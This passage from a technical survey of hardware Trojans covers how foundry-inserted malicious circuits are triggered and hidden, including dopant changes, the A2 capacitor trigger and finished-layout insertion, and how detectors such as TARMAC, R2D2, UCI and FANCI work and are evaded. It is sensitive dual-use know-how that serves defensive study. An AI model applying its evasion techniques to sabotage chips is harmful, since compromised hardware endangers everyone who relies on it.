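| Test patterns | Two-signal triggers fired | Four-signal triggers fired | Four-signal Trojans detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard defect test | 74.6% | 19.7% | 13.4% |
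| 100,000 random patterns | 98.8% | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 99.4% | 93.5% | 82.8% |

Detection rates are lower than firing rates because the payload's effect also has to reach an output. A kill switch that freezes the whole chip would be obvious once it fired, but later gates may mask a corrupted bit. Random patterns found nearly as many Trojans as MERO, but MERO needed only about 14,500 patterns on average instead of 100,000. The defect test did badly partly because it contains so few patterns.

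MERO still fired 92.6 percent of the triggers on three circuits when the triggers counted rare events with a 32-state counter. But these counters kept their count between events, like the sequence trigger that stores its progress. Triggers that reset after a wrong event could be much harder to fire.

MERO performed poorly on larger circuits. Gohil and colleagues cite a result of only 0.2 percent on a processor. *AdaTest* (2022), a later proposal for generating tests, attributes MERO's weakness partly to its search method, which changes existing patterns slightly and so explores only a small part of the possible inputs. Setting every rare signal 1,000 times can also take too long to be practical.

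Later methods work out which signals can take their rare values at the same time. TARMAC, which Yangdi Lyu and Prabhat Mishra published in 2021, checks whether any single input gives a whole group of signals their rare values. It collects groups that are as large as possible and creates one test input for each. *DETERRENT*, by Gohil and colleagues, finds such groups with a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error. The system gets a larger reward for a larger group, so that it covers as many possible triggers as it can with few inputs.

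A single test input can check for many possible triggers. In the 23,511-gate processor, 1,005 signals each had a value they rarely took, and the training system found an input that made 53 of them take their rare values at once. That input would fire all 292,825 possible triggers made of four of those signals.

Neither 25,000 random test patterns nor the commercial tool's 796 patterns triggered any of 100 random Trojans in that processor. TARMAC triggered all 100 with 25,000 patterns. DETERRENT triggered 97 with 1,304 patterns, which took less than 12 hours to generate. DETERRENT also did well as the number of signals in each trigger grew from 4 to 12, though Gohil and colleagues show this only for a circuit with 2,416 gates.

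All these methods need a Trojan-free netlist to generate the test patterns and expected outputs, so they suit a trusted design made by an untrusted foundry. A mismatch is strong evidence of a defect or an alteration. Unlike a random defect, a Trojan would cause the same mismatch in every chip.

### When the attacker chooses the place

The high detection rates depend heavily on how researchers plant the Trojans. An attacker at a foundry has no reason to choose trigger signals at random, but Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) found in *ATTRITION* that researchers had evaluated all eight detection methods in their study on Trojans with randomly chosen trigger signals.

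They therefore trained a reinforcement-learning system to play the attacker. It looks for rare signals that are very unlikely to all take their rare values at once under a typical set of test patterns. The combination must still be possible, or the trigger would never fire. The system never sees the defender's patterns. For the main comparison, the researchers restricted it to four-signal triggers.

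TARMAC, the best of the four logic-testing methods, missed an average of 14 percent of the random Trojans and 75 percent of the chosen ones across eight designs. Even the combined patterns from all four methods missed 64 percent of the chosen Trojans. One case study used the same method of choosing Trojans to put a kill switch in mor1kx, an open-source processor with about 158,000 gates.

In the mor1kx design, each rare signal had a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. If the signals were independent, a trigger needing four of them would fire at most once in 10^16 random patterns on average, or once in 116 days at a billion patterns per second. TARMAC's targeted patterns fired 99 of 100 triggers built from randomly chosen signals, but only 13 when the attacker chose the signals. When triggers used more signals, up to ten each, TARMAC missed every Trojan whose signals the attacker chose on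 the three largest designs.

Gohil and colleagues wrote their own versions of several detection methods because the code wasn't public, and stopped each one after 24 hours. The original developers might have got better results, but the drop from 99 to 13 is still too large to dismiss. The fault Gohil's team identified affects many other published detection rates, including those for DETERRENT, which the same research group produced in the same year and also tested on random Trojans.

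### What changes with scale

The largest design in *ATTRITION* is a GPS module with 193,141 gates. Rubin is about 170,000 times as large, again assuming ten transistors per gate. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes the same gap for ordinary system chips, which combine processors, memory and other functions. These chips typically have tens to hundreds of millions of standard cells and tens of billions of transistors, while the standard academic circuits have a few thousand gates.

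Testing seems to get worse at finding Trojans well before designs reach billions of transistors. TARMAC missed 48 percent of random Trojans in an encryption circuit with 161,161 gates and 62 percent in the GPS module. MERO caught at most 1 percent in any of the four designs with more than 20,000 gates. Size isn't the only cause, because TARMAC missed only 1 percent in mor1kx, which is almost as large as the encryption circuit. The researchers also used stricter definitions of a rare signal for the bigger designs.

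The number of possible triggers grows much faster than the size of the chip. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that a circuit with just 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers of up to four signals, and about 100 billion possible Trojans counting the places where the payload could go. With 1,000 rare signals, there are about 41 billion groups of four, which would take 41 seconds to try at one group per test and a billion tests per second. With a million rare signals, there are about 4 × 10^22 groups, which would take 1.3 million years at the same rate.

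An attacker needs only one of these groups, but the defender has to cover every group an attacker might pick. The attacker can look for a part of the chip that few programs use, pick signals that rarely coincide, and check in simulation that ordinary tests don't activate the trigger. Good test patterns cover many groups at once, but the attacker can respond by adding another signal to the trigger, which takes about one more gate.

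Scan chains help defenders by letting testers set the flip-flops around a block of logic directly, which divides the chip into smaller pieces. AI chips also contain many copies of the same processing core, so a tester can send identical patterns to all the copies and compare their outputs. This would expose a Trojan in one copy if the patterns triggered it. Neither approach helps much against a trigger that combines signals from distant parts of the chip, and comparing cores can't reveal a Trojan that all of them contain.

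False alarms also become a problem at this scale, mainly for methods that judge each cell by its appearance or connections. If such a method wrongly flagged one clean cell in a million, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms on a chip with a billion cells. Even if it also found every cell of a 50-cell Trojan, fewer than 5 percent of the flagged cells would be malicious. At an hour per alarm, one engineer would need about six months to check them all, and almost as long for a clean chip.

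The method could flag fewer cells, but it would then miss more real Trojans. It would need an error rate of one in a billion to bring the expected number of false alarms down to one. The false alarms also tend to fall on the parts of a chip where a Trojan would fit best. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026) note in *ADVERSARIAL* that searches for rarely active or oddly connected logic often flag legitimate clock gates and test circuitry. An engineer who dismisses all clock gates as harmless would remove many false alarms but might also miss a kill switch that stops the clock.

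### The search as a logic problem

An inspector who has netlists for both the suspect chip and a clean one can compare them without trying inputs one by one. The inspector can model a larger circuit in which both designs receive the same inputs, each pair of matching outputs feeds an XOR gate, and the XOR results are combined into a final output that is 1 if any pair differs. An input that makes the final output 1 exposes a difference between the designs. If no such input exists, the two circuits compute the same thing.

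Finding that input is a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula true. With n variables there are 2^n choices. A restricted version called 3-SAT, in which each clause of the formula has at most three variables, is NP-complete. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" here means that the running time grows only as a polynomial, such as n² or n³. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, which is the question of whether P equals NP.

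NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real circuits are often much easier. DETERRENT uses a SAT solver to check groups of rare signals, and a single check on the 23,511-gate processor took a few seconds. Commercial tools for checking designs use similar methods. A large chip still contains too much logic to analyse as one formula, and Popryho and colleagues note in *ADVERSARIAL* that engineers have to simplify designs or divide them into parts.

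Memory makes the problem harder. A circuit with flip-flops can respond differently to the same input depending on earlier inputs, so the inspector needs to know whether any sequence of inputs leads from the starting state to a state where the two designs differ. This is a reachability problem, and the SAT problem above is the special case where the sequence has one step.

An inspector can copy the circuit once for each clock cycle, connect each copy's flip-flop outputs to the next copy, and give the whole chain to a SAT solver. Finding a Trojan that waits for a 56-bit counter to fill would take about 7 × 10^16 copies, so this method can't find it directly. The inspector could instead look for a proof that covers all cycles at once, or let the flip-flops start with any values, including those of an almost full counter. Allowing any starting values can produce false alarms, because the real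 chip may never reach some of those states.

Until recently, theorists could add a further argument for why such searches must be slow. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time as

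(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

for a formula with n variables and m clauses. The O( ) notation leaves out constant factors. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so no fixed c can work. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal research model found independently in the same month. Both have computer-checked proofs. The hypothesis therefore can't serve as a reason why finding a Trojan must take exponential time. Whether P equals NP is still open, so a fast general method isn't ruled out, but nobody has found one.

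The refutation doesn't make chips any easier to check in practice. The new exponent falls below n so slowly that it would still be about 0.9n with a billion variables, assuming base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that the version with the stated running time needs at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses to do better than trying every possibility, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. On any formula that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm tries every possibility, and existing SAT solvers are far better.

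Even an instant SAT solver would not help a buyer who has only a sealed chip, because the solver needs the circuit's netlist and the buyer can only apply inputs and observe outputs. If the chip reacts to a single secret 64-bit value and otherwise behaves normally, each test that doesn't trigger it rules out only one value. At a billion tests per second, finding the secret value would take an average of 585 years with random tests, or about 292 years if no test is repeated. No algorithm can improve on that without other information about the chip, such as its power use, its timing or pictures of its circuitry.

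## How small can a malicious change made at the factory be?

A foundry can put a Trojan into a clean design without adding a transistor or a wire. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed this in simulation by changing only the impurities in existing transistors. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a processor the team manufactured with a malicious trigger about the size of one flip-flop. The trigger gives an attacker control of the machine. A third team added a much larger Trojan to a finished layout with little more than an hour of computing.

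All three assume a trusted design and a dishonest foundry, or at least one dishonest person with access to the foundry's files. Engineers label each manufacturing generation by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes that make smaller transistors. The malicious chips described below came from fairly old 65 nm and 130 nm processes, whereas the most advanced foundries now offer 3 nm.

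### Wrong impurities in the right places

A standard inverter has two transistors. One connects the output to the supply voltage when the input is 0, and the other connects it to ground when the input is 1. They respond in opposite ways because the foundry implants different dopants in them. Becker and colleagues showed that the wrong dopants can turn the first transistor into a permanent connection to the supply and cut the second off from ground, so the output is always 1. The wires and the outlines of the transistors still match the layout.

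They applied this to a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Encryption software needs keys that nobody can guess, and the generator supplies 128 random bits at a time. A noisy circuit provides the randomness. A digital stage stores two secret 128-bit values, K and c, and computes each output r as

r = AES_K(c)

where AES is a standard cipher, here encrypting c with the key K. The stage keeps changing both values, so an outsider has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing r.

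The Trojan fixes every bit of K, and all but n bits of c, at values the attacker knows, so only 2^n outputs are possible. For n = 32, that is about 4.3 billion, few enough for a computer to try them all. Someone who doesn't know the fixed values would see nothing odd, because AES produces random-looking outputs even from inputs that differ in only a few bits. With n = 32, the altered generator passed every test in NIST's test suite for random numbers. A larger n would make the change harder to notice but give the attacker more values to try.

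The generator also tests itself each time it powers up. It replaces the noisy circuit with a known sequence of bits, computes a 32-bit checksum from four outputs, and compares it with a stored value. The Trojan changes the outputs, so the checksum would normally be wrong. But a 32-bit checksum has only 4.3 billion possible values, and the attacker can try different constants in a simulation until one set gives the right checksum. The self-test then passes, and it still catches ordinary defects. Testers have no easy alternative, because Intel left scan chains out of this block for fear that they would weaken its security.

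This Trojan adds nothing to the chip, but it changes many transistors. For n = 32, the attacker has to alter four transistors in each of 224 flip-flops, giving nearly 900 transistors the wrong doping.

The second example alters only two gates, in a circuit that performs part of the AES cipher and is protected against power analysis, a technique for working out a secret key from small variations in a chip's power use. The protected circuit computes each signal together with its opposite and randomly swaps the two, which hides most of the link between data and power use. Becker and colleagues changed the gates so that a particular combination of data bits lets current flow straight from the supply to ground, regardless of the random swap. The gates' outputs remain correct, so no test of the chip's functions can find the change.

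An attacker who knows which combination to look for can recover the key from the extra current. In the simulated attack, predictions based on the correct key had a correlation of up to 0.997 with the power use. The common power attacks the researchers tried worked no better on the altered circuit than on the clean one, so an evaluator using them would have no reason to suspect a change. The attacker must be close enough to the device to measure its power use.

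Both examples used a 45 nm cell library, and Becker and colleagues did not report making a chip. They had some evidence that a foundry could make such changes, because companies already used very similar doping changes commercially to disguise circuits from competitors.

Doping changes are poorly suited to a kill switch. A gate with a fixed output is faulty from the start, so a chip disabled this way would fail its first test. Yang and colleagues point out that the attacker can work only with the existing circuits, which makes an elaborate trigger difficult to build. They describe a later proposal in which the altered gate malfunctions only when the supply voltage dips, which gives the attacker some control but requires access to the device's power supply. An earlier idea was to change the dopant concentration so that a chip wears out early.

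### Making the doping visible

Becker and colleagues thought their Trojans were practically invisible to anyone photographing the chip. If they were right, nobody could confirm that a chip was "golden", meaning free of Trojans. That would also weaken the many other detection methods that need a golden chip for comparison.

A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that the doping is visible under a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which scans a surface with a beam of electrons and counts the electrons that come back out. At suitable beam settings, more electrons leave the surface than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged. The silicon underneath can replace the missing electrons, but how well it does so depends on the types of dopant around each metal contact. A contact that is well supplied with electrons stays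 at a low voltage and looks bright, while a poorly supplied one pulls some of the escaping electrons back and looks dark.

The researchers used a 180 nm test chip with no Trojan. It had cells whose function depends only on their doping, a design meant to stop competitors from copying circuits. After polishing the chip down to the contact layer, the researchers could tell apart all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon, which were hardly distinguishable under an optical microscope.

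Sugawara's test shows that changes in the type of dopant can, in principle, be detected. Becker's second Trojan also narrows the doped area of some transistors. The test did not cover that change, but the same gates contain dopants of the wrong type, which should make them detectable.

The amount of imaging required is a bigger obstacle. An inspector has to photograph the contact layer as well as the wiring, and telling all four combinations apart takes up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that an AES circuit with 15,000 gates fills 77 images at the lower magnification, or about 194 gates per image. At that rate, a chip of Rubin's size, with some 34 billion gates, would need about 170 million images for this one layer, and up to 16 times as many at the higher magnification. Dorschel and colleagues also expect dopant-sensitive images of an entire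 chip to be expensive and difficult to obtain at a uniformly high quality.

An inspector could save most of this effort by photographing only the random number generator and other blocks that handle secrets. That would be a sensible check against the two Trojans Becker's team described, but it would miss a change in any block the inspector didn't photograph.

### A trigger that stores electric charge

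Yang and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, wanted a trigger that would survive testing like a long digital counter but take up far less space. Their solution, A2, counts with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Whenever a chosen wire in the processor switches, a very small capacitor passes some charge to a larger one. The voltage V on the larger capacitor then rises by

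ΔV = C_unit × (V_DD − V) / (C_unit + C_main)

where C_unit and C_main are the sizes of the two capacitors and V_DD is the chip's supply voltage. The steps shrink as the capacitor fills. If each one closes a tenth of the remaining gap, for example, the voltage passes half of V_DD after seven steps.

Charge also leaks out constantly. If the wire switches only now and then, the capacitor loses each bit of charge before the next arrives, and the voltage stays close to zero. If the wire switches quickly enough for long enough, charge builds up faster than it leaks, and the trigger fires once the voltage passes a threshold. When the switching stops, leakage empties the capacitor and the trigger resets. A tester would therefore have to cause many of these unusual events in quick succession to fire the trigger.

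The attacker needs a wire that ordinary programs rarely switch but a malicious program can switch at will. In the OR1200, the open-source processor that Yang and colleagues attacked, about 3 percent of wires had almost no activity while a benchmark program ran. They chose the wire that signals a division by zero. Ordinary software has no reason to divide by zero repeatedly, but the OR1200 records the event and continues, so an attacker's program can do it hundreds of times in a row. Once the trigger fires, it flips the processor's privilege bit, giving the attacker's program full control. A second version has two capacitors and fires only if a program keeps alternating between signed and unsigned division.

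Yang and colleagues had the processor made in a 65 nm process and tested ten chips. Both versions of the attack worked on all ten, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary benchmark programs, run at the same temperatures, never triggered either version. Five programs are a small sample of what a processor might run in its lifetime, so others might trigger the attack by accident. Even then, the activation might go unnoticed, because most software runs the same with or without the extra privileges.

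The chips also carried separate copies of the triggers, so the team could measure how many times a wire has to switch to set one off. One type of trigger uses the chip's ordinary transistors, and the other uses thicker transistors, which leak less current and normally drive a chip's pins.

| Type of transistor | Switching rate (million per second) | Switches needed, measured | Switches needed, simulated |
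|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 120 | 7.4 | 7 |
| Ordinary | 34.3 | 8.4 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 10.9 | 11.6 | 10 |
| Thick | 120 | 12.6 | 14 |
| Thick | 9.2 | 11.6 | 13 |
| Thick | 1.9 | 13.5 | 12 |

The ordinary type needs more switches when they come more slowly, because more charge leaks away between them. At 10.9 million switches per second, it did not fire on two of the ten chips. Heat increases leakage, so a hot chip generally needs faster switching than a cold one. An attacker could use this to make a Trojan that fires only in a cold climate.

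A2's trigger measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres on a chip of 2.1 square millimetres, or about one part in 160,000 of the area. A digital circuit that Yang's team built to do the same job took 91 cells and about 30 times the space. They describe A2 as needing as little as one gate, which slightly understates the change, because the attacker also has to add a gate to the reset line of the privilege bit and run wires between the parts. The total is still a tiny fraction of the 1,341 gates in King's login backdoor.

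To use A2, an attacker must alter the chip's layout before manufacture and later run a program on the finished machine. Altering the layout includes finding the right wire and flip-flop, which are not labeled. Yang and colleagues knew where to look because they had designed the chip. They argue that a foundry employee could manage without this knowledge by recovering the netlist from the layout, simulating it, and running programs that make the privilege bit change at known moments. They did find the bit this way. They thought that code in a web page, or a radar detecting a certain type of aircraft, might also trigger the attack, but did not test either.

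The same trigger could drive a kill switch, since it works regardless of what the payload does. But the ordinary type stayed active for only about 1 microsecond after the switching stopped, and the thick type for about 5 microseconds, so a payload that only reset the processor would do little more than crash the machine once.

### Counting the switches

A2 fires only after unusually fast switching, so a defender can look for that. *R2D2* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposed a small circuit that counts how often a guarded signal switches within a fixed number of clock cycles and interrupts the processor if the count reaches a limit. Privileged software sets the limit and the number of cycles after manufacture, so a foundry can't read them from the layout.

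They tested the detector on their own ARM-compatible processor, to which they had added a Trojan like A2. In simulation, the Trojan fired after 180 switches. The detector, with its limit set to 64 switches in 256 clock cycles, raised the alarm first and prevented the attack. They also manufactured the chip in a 130 nm process and say they verified that the Trojan and the detector both worked, but the signals they published come from simulation.

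Those settings would have been too slow for the Michigan chip, where the trigger fired after 7 to 14 switches. The detector would probably still have raised an alarm, because the attack program keeps dividing, but only after the attacker had gained control. A lower limit would respond sooner but cause more false alarms.

The bigger difficulty is choosing which signals to guard. The detector for one signal needed about 80 gates and took up about 14 times the area of the Trojan. A thousand detectors would need around 80,000 gates, or somewhat fewer if they shared parts. That is a small fraction of a chip with billions of gates, but if 3 percent of the chip's wires are suitable for an attack, a thousand detectors would cover almost none of them. Guarding only the signals that a program can easily control would shorten the list, but this would work only if the designers chose the same signals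 as the attacker.

Attackers can also change the trigger. In *Revisiting Capacitor-Based Trojan Design*, Bidmeshki, Subramani and Makris (2019) simulated the original design and five variants in a 15 nm process model, and all six worked. One variant collects charge from several wires in turn, so each wire switches less often and may stay below R2D2's limit. Others split the large capacitor into smaller ones, or start with a full capacitor and drain it.

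These variants were designed in response to another defence, a program that searches a design's transistors for large capacitors in an arrangement like A2's. According to Bidmeshki and colleagues, the program would find A2 but miss all five variants. They had more confidence in information flow tracking, which follows how signals can influence one another through both the digital and analog parts of a circuit. It can find such triggers if someone has labelled the sensitive signals correctly, though it may also flag harmless circuits. Both methods examine a design file, so a defender would have to reconstruct the circuit from the finished chip before using them to detect a change made by the foundry.

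*DELTA* (Gupta, Desai and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for a fast-switching wire by taking the trigger's charge from the clock, which switches constantly. The wire chosen to activate the trigger only has to hold the value 1 for longer than it would in any normal program. In one simulated configuration, about 40 clock cycles were enough. R2D2 counts switches, so a wire that switches only once gives it little to detect.

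Gupta and colleagues also designed the trigger to escape BIAS, a method that uses built-in circuits to switch suspect wires very quickly during testing, to try to set off any trigger attached to them. They report that it evades both defences. It uses 29 transistors and about 1 microwatt of power. On a chip like Rubin, that would be one transistor in every 12 billion. These results come from simulation with a 16 nm model, so nobody has yet shown that the trigger would fire reliably on real chips, with their process variation.

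Yang and colleagues thought the best defence was to have trusted circuits check a processor's behaviour while it runs. Such a monitor could detect the effects of an attack, such as a program gaining privileges it never requested, even if the monitor's designers did not know how the trigger works. However, it can detect only the kinds of misbehaviour they anticipated, and it might not be trustworthy if the same dishonest foundry made it.

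### An hour's work on a finished layout

The A2 team had designed the chip themselves and placed their Trojan by hand. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) asked how hard the job would be for a foundry employee who has only the layout and little time, since foundries keep a layout only briefly before production starts. They used a method published earlier that year in *Side-Channel Trojan Insertion* (Perez, Imran and colleagues, 2021), which relies on ordinary commercial design software. This software has a function called an engineering change order, which chip companies use to fix the small bugs they often find after finishing a layout. It fits new cells into the gaps between existing ones and connects them, while leaving the rest of the design in place.

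One Trojan leaks an encryption key through the chip's power use. It contains a ring oscillator, a loop of gates that draws current by switching continuously. Two bits of the key set the loop's speed, so the chip draws one of four levels of current, and anyone measuring the current can work out the two bits. The Trojan then moves to the next pair, so a 128-bit key takes 64 readings. It runs only after an encryption has finished, when the surrounding circuit is quiet, and it never changes a result.

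The researchers put four of these Trojans into a 65 nm chip with four encryption circuits and had it manufactured. The computing took 71 minutes: 17 to recover the netlist from the layout, 48 to estimate the circuit's speed and power, and 6 to insert all four Trojans. Rebuilding the layout from scratch with the Trojans included would have taken over 6 hours and might have changed the chip's performance.

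All 25 chips leaked while otherwise functioning normally. On one of the four circuits, the gaps were far apart, so the tool had to spread out the Trojan's cells. The steps between current levels on that circuit were about 60 microamperes instead of the planned 200. The levels nearly overlapped across different chips, but all four remained easy to tell apart on any single chip.

The attack would be harder in practice than these results suggest. The 71 minutes exclude the time a person needs to find the encryption circuit and its key in the layout, which Perez and Pagliarini say is hard to estimate. AES has a regular structure that an expert can recognise, but other ciphers are harder to spot. The team also took its measurements in favourable conditions, reading the first eight bits of a key they had set themselves with the other three encryption circuits switched off. On a large processor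 with many active parts, changes of a few microamperes would be much harder to see.

Inserting the Trojan should take no longer on a big chip, because the tool changes only a small area. But analysing the speed and power of a whole chip with billions of transistors would take far longer than 48 minutes. Perez and Pagliarini suggest that an attacker could accept a rougher estimate, which makes the Trojan easier to detect or less likely to work. They also suggest cutting out one part of the layout and analysing only that, but they did not try this and warn that putting the part back could damage the design.

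This Trojan is large compared with A2. It raised the share of the area filled with cells from 72 to 73 percent on the biggest circuit and from 53 to 67 percent on the smallest. Perez and Pagliarini expect that an inspector who photographed the chip's layers would probably find it, and that specialised power measurements might reveal the regular fluctuation after each encryption. A rarer trigger would make the power measurements less effective. The same tools can insert any kind of malicious logic, including a much smaller kill switch.

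Designers could try to leave no room for malicious additions. Perez and Pagliarini estimate that cells would have to fill more than 95 percent of the chip, which is very hard in new processes. Filling the gaps with dummy cells could also raise the power lost to leakage by 40 to 50 percent. An attacker can remove dummy cells that do nothing, so a stricter version fills the gaps with working logic that a test can check. Yang and colleagues object that the test would have to cover all of this logic, because one spot where a missing cell would go unnoticed is enough for A2. The extra cells also take up space that the chip's own wires need.

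### How far the results carry over to newer chips

The three malicious processors and encryption chips made in silicon are at least several manufacturing generations behind current AI chips. Simulations suggest that the capacitor trigger would still work with smaller transistors. A2 depends on a balance between charging and leakage, and Yang and colleagues found the 65 nm process awkward for it because the thin insulating layer in the transistors leaks a lot. Newer processes use better insulating materials. In Bidmeshki's 15 nm simulation, the original design fired after 665 nanoseconds of switching, then stayed active for 93 nanoseconds, about a tenth as long as on the 65 nm chips.

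The Michigan measurements give some idea of how reliable such figures are. Simulation predicted the number of switches to within two. It also predicted that the thick-transistor version would stay active for 25 microseconds, but on the actual chips it stayed active for only about 5. An attacker designing for a new process could therefore be fairly sure that a trigger would fire, but less sure how long it would stay active.

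Yang and colleagues expected A2 to be easier to hide in an Intel or AMD processor than in the simple OR1200, because those processors have more suitable wires. But they also have several copies of units such as the divider, and a program can't easily control which copy it uses. The attacker would have to connect the trigger to all of them or accept that it would sometimes fail.

More recent research has mostly extended the idea to other kinds of circuit. *LATENT* (2025), a framework that uses a language model to insert Trojans into analog designs, cites work showing that A2-like triggers can also badly degrade circuits that process continuous signals. The trigger in *SenTrojan*'s sensor attacks responds to the frequency or strength of an incoming signal, but only if the signal lasts longer than a brief factory test. An attacker can send this signal from outside, without running any software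 on the device. Work on digital layouts has also reached smaller sizes. Dorschel swapped look-alike cells at 28 nm, and a contest covered attacking and defending 7 nm layouts, though it used design files rather than manufactured chips.

The evidence on doping is older. Becker's Trojans were only simulated, at 45 nm, and the contacts that Sugawara's team photographed at 180 nm were far larger than those on a current chip. It is still unclear whether the altered gates would work at 3 nm and whether a microscope could tell them apart from normal ones. A foundry's engineers could probably find out, since they routinely examine their own failed chips.

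## What can be found by analysing a design before it is manufactured?

Analysing a design can expose most Trojans whose makers did not expect the analysis, and a formal proof can rule out particular kinds of misbehaviour. No existing method can show that a large design contains no Trojan. Between 2010 and 2013, researchers published three detectors that caught every Trojan in their early tests, but by the end of 2014 new Trojans had evaded all three. Researchers now report near-perfect scores for machine-learning detectors on small circuits, but these detectors do much worse on larger ones.

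Here the design itself is untrusted, and the Trojan is already in the RTL or the netlist. The defender can read the whole design but usually has no clean copy to compare it with.

### Circuits that stay idle during testing

Engineers run large sets of tests on a design in simulation, and a Trojan must stay inactive during these tests to avoid being noticed. In 2010, Hicks and colleagues based a detection method on this, treating circuitry as suspicious if it had no effect on any test result.

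The simplest version would flag lines of code that no test executes, but an attacker can evade this check. Suppose a circuit outputs the attacker's value when two control bits are both 1, and a good value otherwise. The attacker can write the code so that tests with the control bits at 00, 01 and 10 execute every line without the attacker's value ever reaching the output.

Their own method, unused circuit identification (UCI), compares signals instead. It lists every pair of signals in which the first can influence the second, runs the tests, and deletes a pair as soon as its two signals differ. If they never differ, a plain wire could replace the logic between them without changing any test result. The example circuit has eight such pairs, and UCI deletes seven of them during the three tests. The remaining pair is the good value and the output, and the Trojan sits between them.

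Hicks and colleagues tried UCI on the core of Leon3, the open-source processor that King's team had also attacked. One of their three Trojans gave an ordinary program the processor's highest privileges. UCI started with 3,046 pairs for this design, and the tests supplied with the processor reduced them to 103. Official certification tests and a few extra ones cut that to 39, the Trojan and 38 harmless pairs.

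They built a system called BlueChip that removes all the suspicious logic automatically, so an engineer doesn't have to judge each pair. It replaces the logic with a wire and adds a circuit that detects when the original would have behaved differently. When that happens, the processor stops and hands the current instruction to trusted software, which computes the same result in another way, for example by using XOR and NAND instructions to carry out an OR. The added hardware slowed programs by about 1.4 percent, and the software slowed them by another 0.3 percent.

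BlueChip blocked all three Trojans, but the processor recovered from only two. The third, which redirected memory accesses, kept part of its state when the processor tried to clear it, so the processor called the software repeatedly without making progress. An attacker could no longer use that Trojan to read memory but could still use it as a kill switch.

### Circuits built to look busy

Two of UCI's developers helped to defeat it a year later. In *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011) used a computer search to find 2,317 small circuits that have a hidden function but contain no pair of signals that always match during testing.

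The smallest such circuit consists of two selectors, which are gates that pass on one of two inputs depending on a third. It has two normal inputs, a and b, and two trigger inputs, t₁ and t₂. The first selector outputs t₂ if t₁ is 1, and a if t₁ is 0. The second outputs b if a is 1, and the first selector's output if a is 0. Unless both trigger inputs are 1, the circuit behaves like an AND gate for a and b. When both are 1, it outputs 1 whenever a is 0, where an AND gate would output 0. Each signal differs from every signal that influences it in at least one harmless test, so UCI deletes all the pairs and flags nothing.

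Sturton and colleagues built a similar circuit into Leon3, using a net 12 extra lines of code. A program that executes a particular instruction twice in a row gains full control of the processor. The altered design passed the official certification tests, and UCI missed the backdoor. No existing test used the chosen instruction, and UCI would have flagged signals that never changed, so they added one test containing the instruction. An attacker who knew the tests could instead pick an instruction that already appears in them.

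More tests make UCI worse at finding such circuits, because each test can only delete pairs from its list. Extra tests also raise the chance of setting off the trigger, but the attacker can respond by making the trigger a longer sequence of instructions. Sturton's team considered several repairs, such as looking for logic that a single gate could replace, and found circuits that evaded each one. They also object more broadly that a set of tests is an incomplete description of what a processor should do, so any detector relying on tests alone has the same gaps.

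### Inputs that almost never matter

FANCI, which Adam Waksman, Matthew Suozzo and Simha Sethumadhavan published in 2013, needs no tests. It looks for wires that almost never affect the signals they feed into. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014), in *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, explain that it gives each input of a logic block a control value, the share of input combinations for which flipping that input changes the output:

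control value = (combinations in which flipping the input changes the output) / (all combinations)

Zhang, Yuan and Xu (2014), in *DeTrust*, work through a small example. A clean circuit computes d₁ AND d₂. The attacker adds two trigger inputs, t₁ and t₂, and when both are 1 the circuit ignores d₁ and outputs d₂. The output is then

f = d₂ AND (d₁ OR (t₁ AND t₂))

and the four inputs have 16 combinations. Flipping t₁ changes the output only if d₂ is 1, d₁ is 0 and t₂ is 1. This is true for two combinations, one for each value of t₁.

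| Input | Combinations in which flipping it matters | Control value |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 2 of 16 | 0.125 |
| t₂ | 2 of 16 | 0.125 |
| d₁ | 6 of 16 | 0.375 |
| d₂ | 10 of 16 | 0.625 |

FANCI combines these values, for example by taking their mean, which is 0.3125 here, and flags the output if the result is below a chosen threshold. A two-bit trigger barely stands out. With k trigger inputs, each has a control value of 1/2^(k+1). For a 32-bit trigger, that is about 1 in 8.6 billion, and the mean falls to about 0.03. The features that protect a trigger from random tests therefore make it easier for FANCI to flag. The tool estimates the values from a sample of input combinations because a large block has too many to check them all.

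Raising the threshold catches more Trojans but also flags more harmless wires. Attackers can also run FANCI on their own designs before delivering them, whereas they may not know which tests a customer will use.

In a 2013 contest, teams tried to hide backdoors from FANCI in designs limited to 10,000 gates, with some exceptions. FANCI's developers had about three days to process the designs and spent roughly an hour examining the results for each one. Waksman and colleagues report that this analysis found every backdoor with a rare trigger, including one that waited for a 66-bit code, but only a few of those that were often active. FANCI isn't meant to find often-active backdoors, because ordinary tests should catch them. However, one of the backdoors it missed switched on with the reset signal, and testers may pay little attention to what a chip does during a reset.

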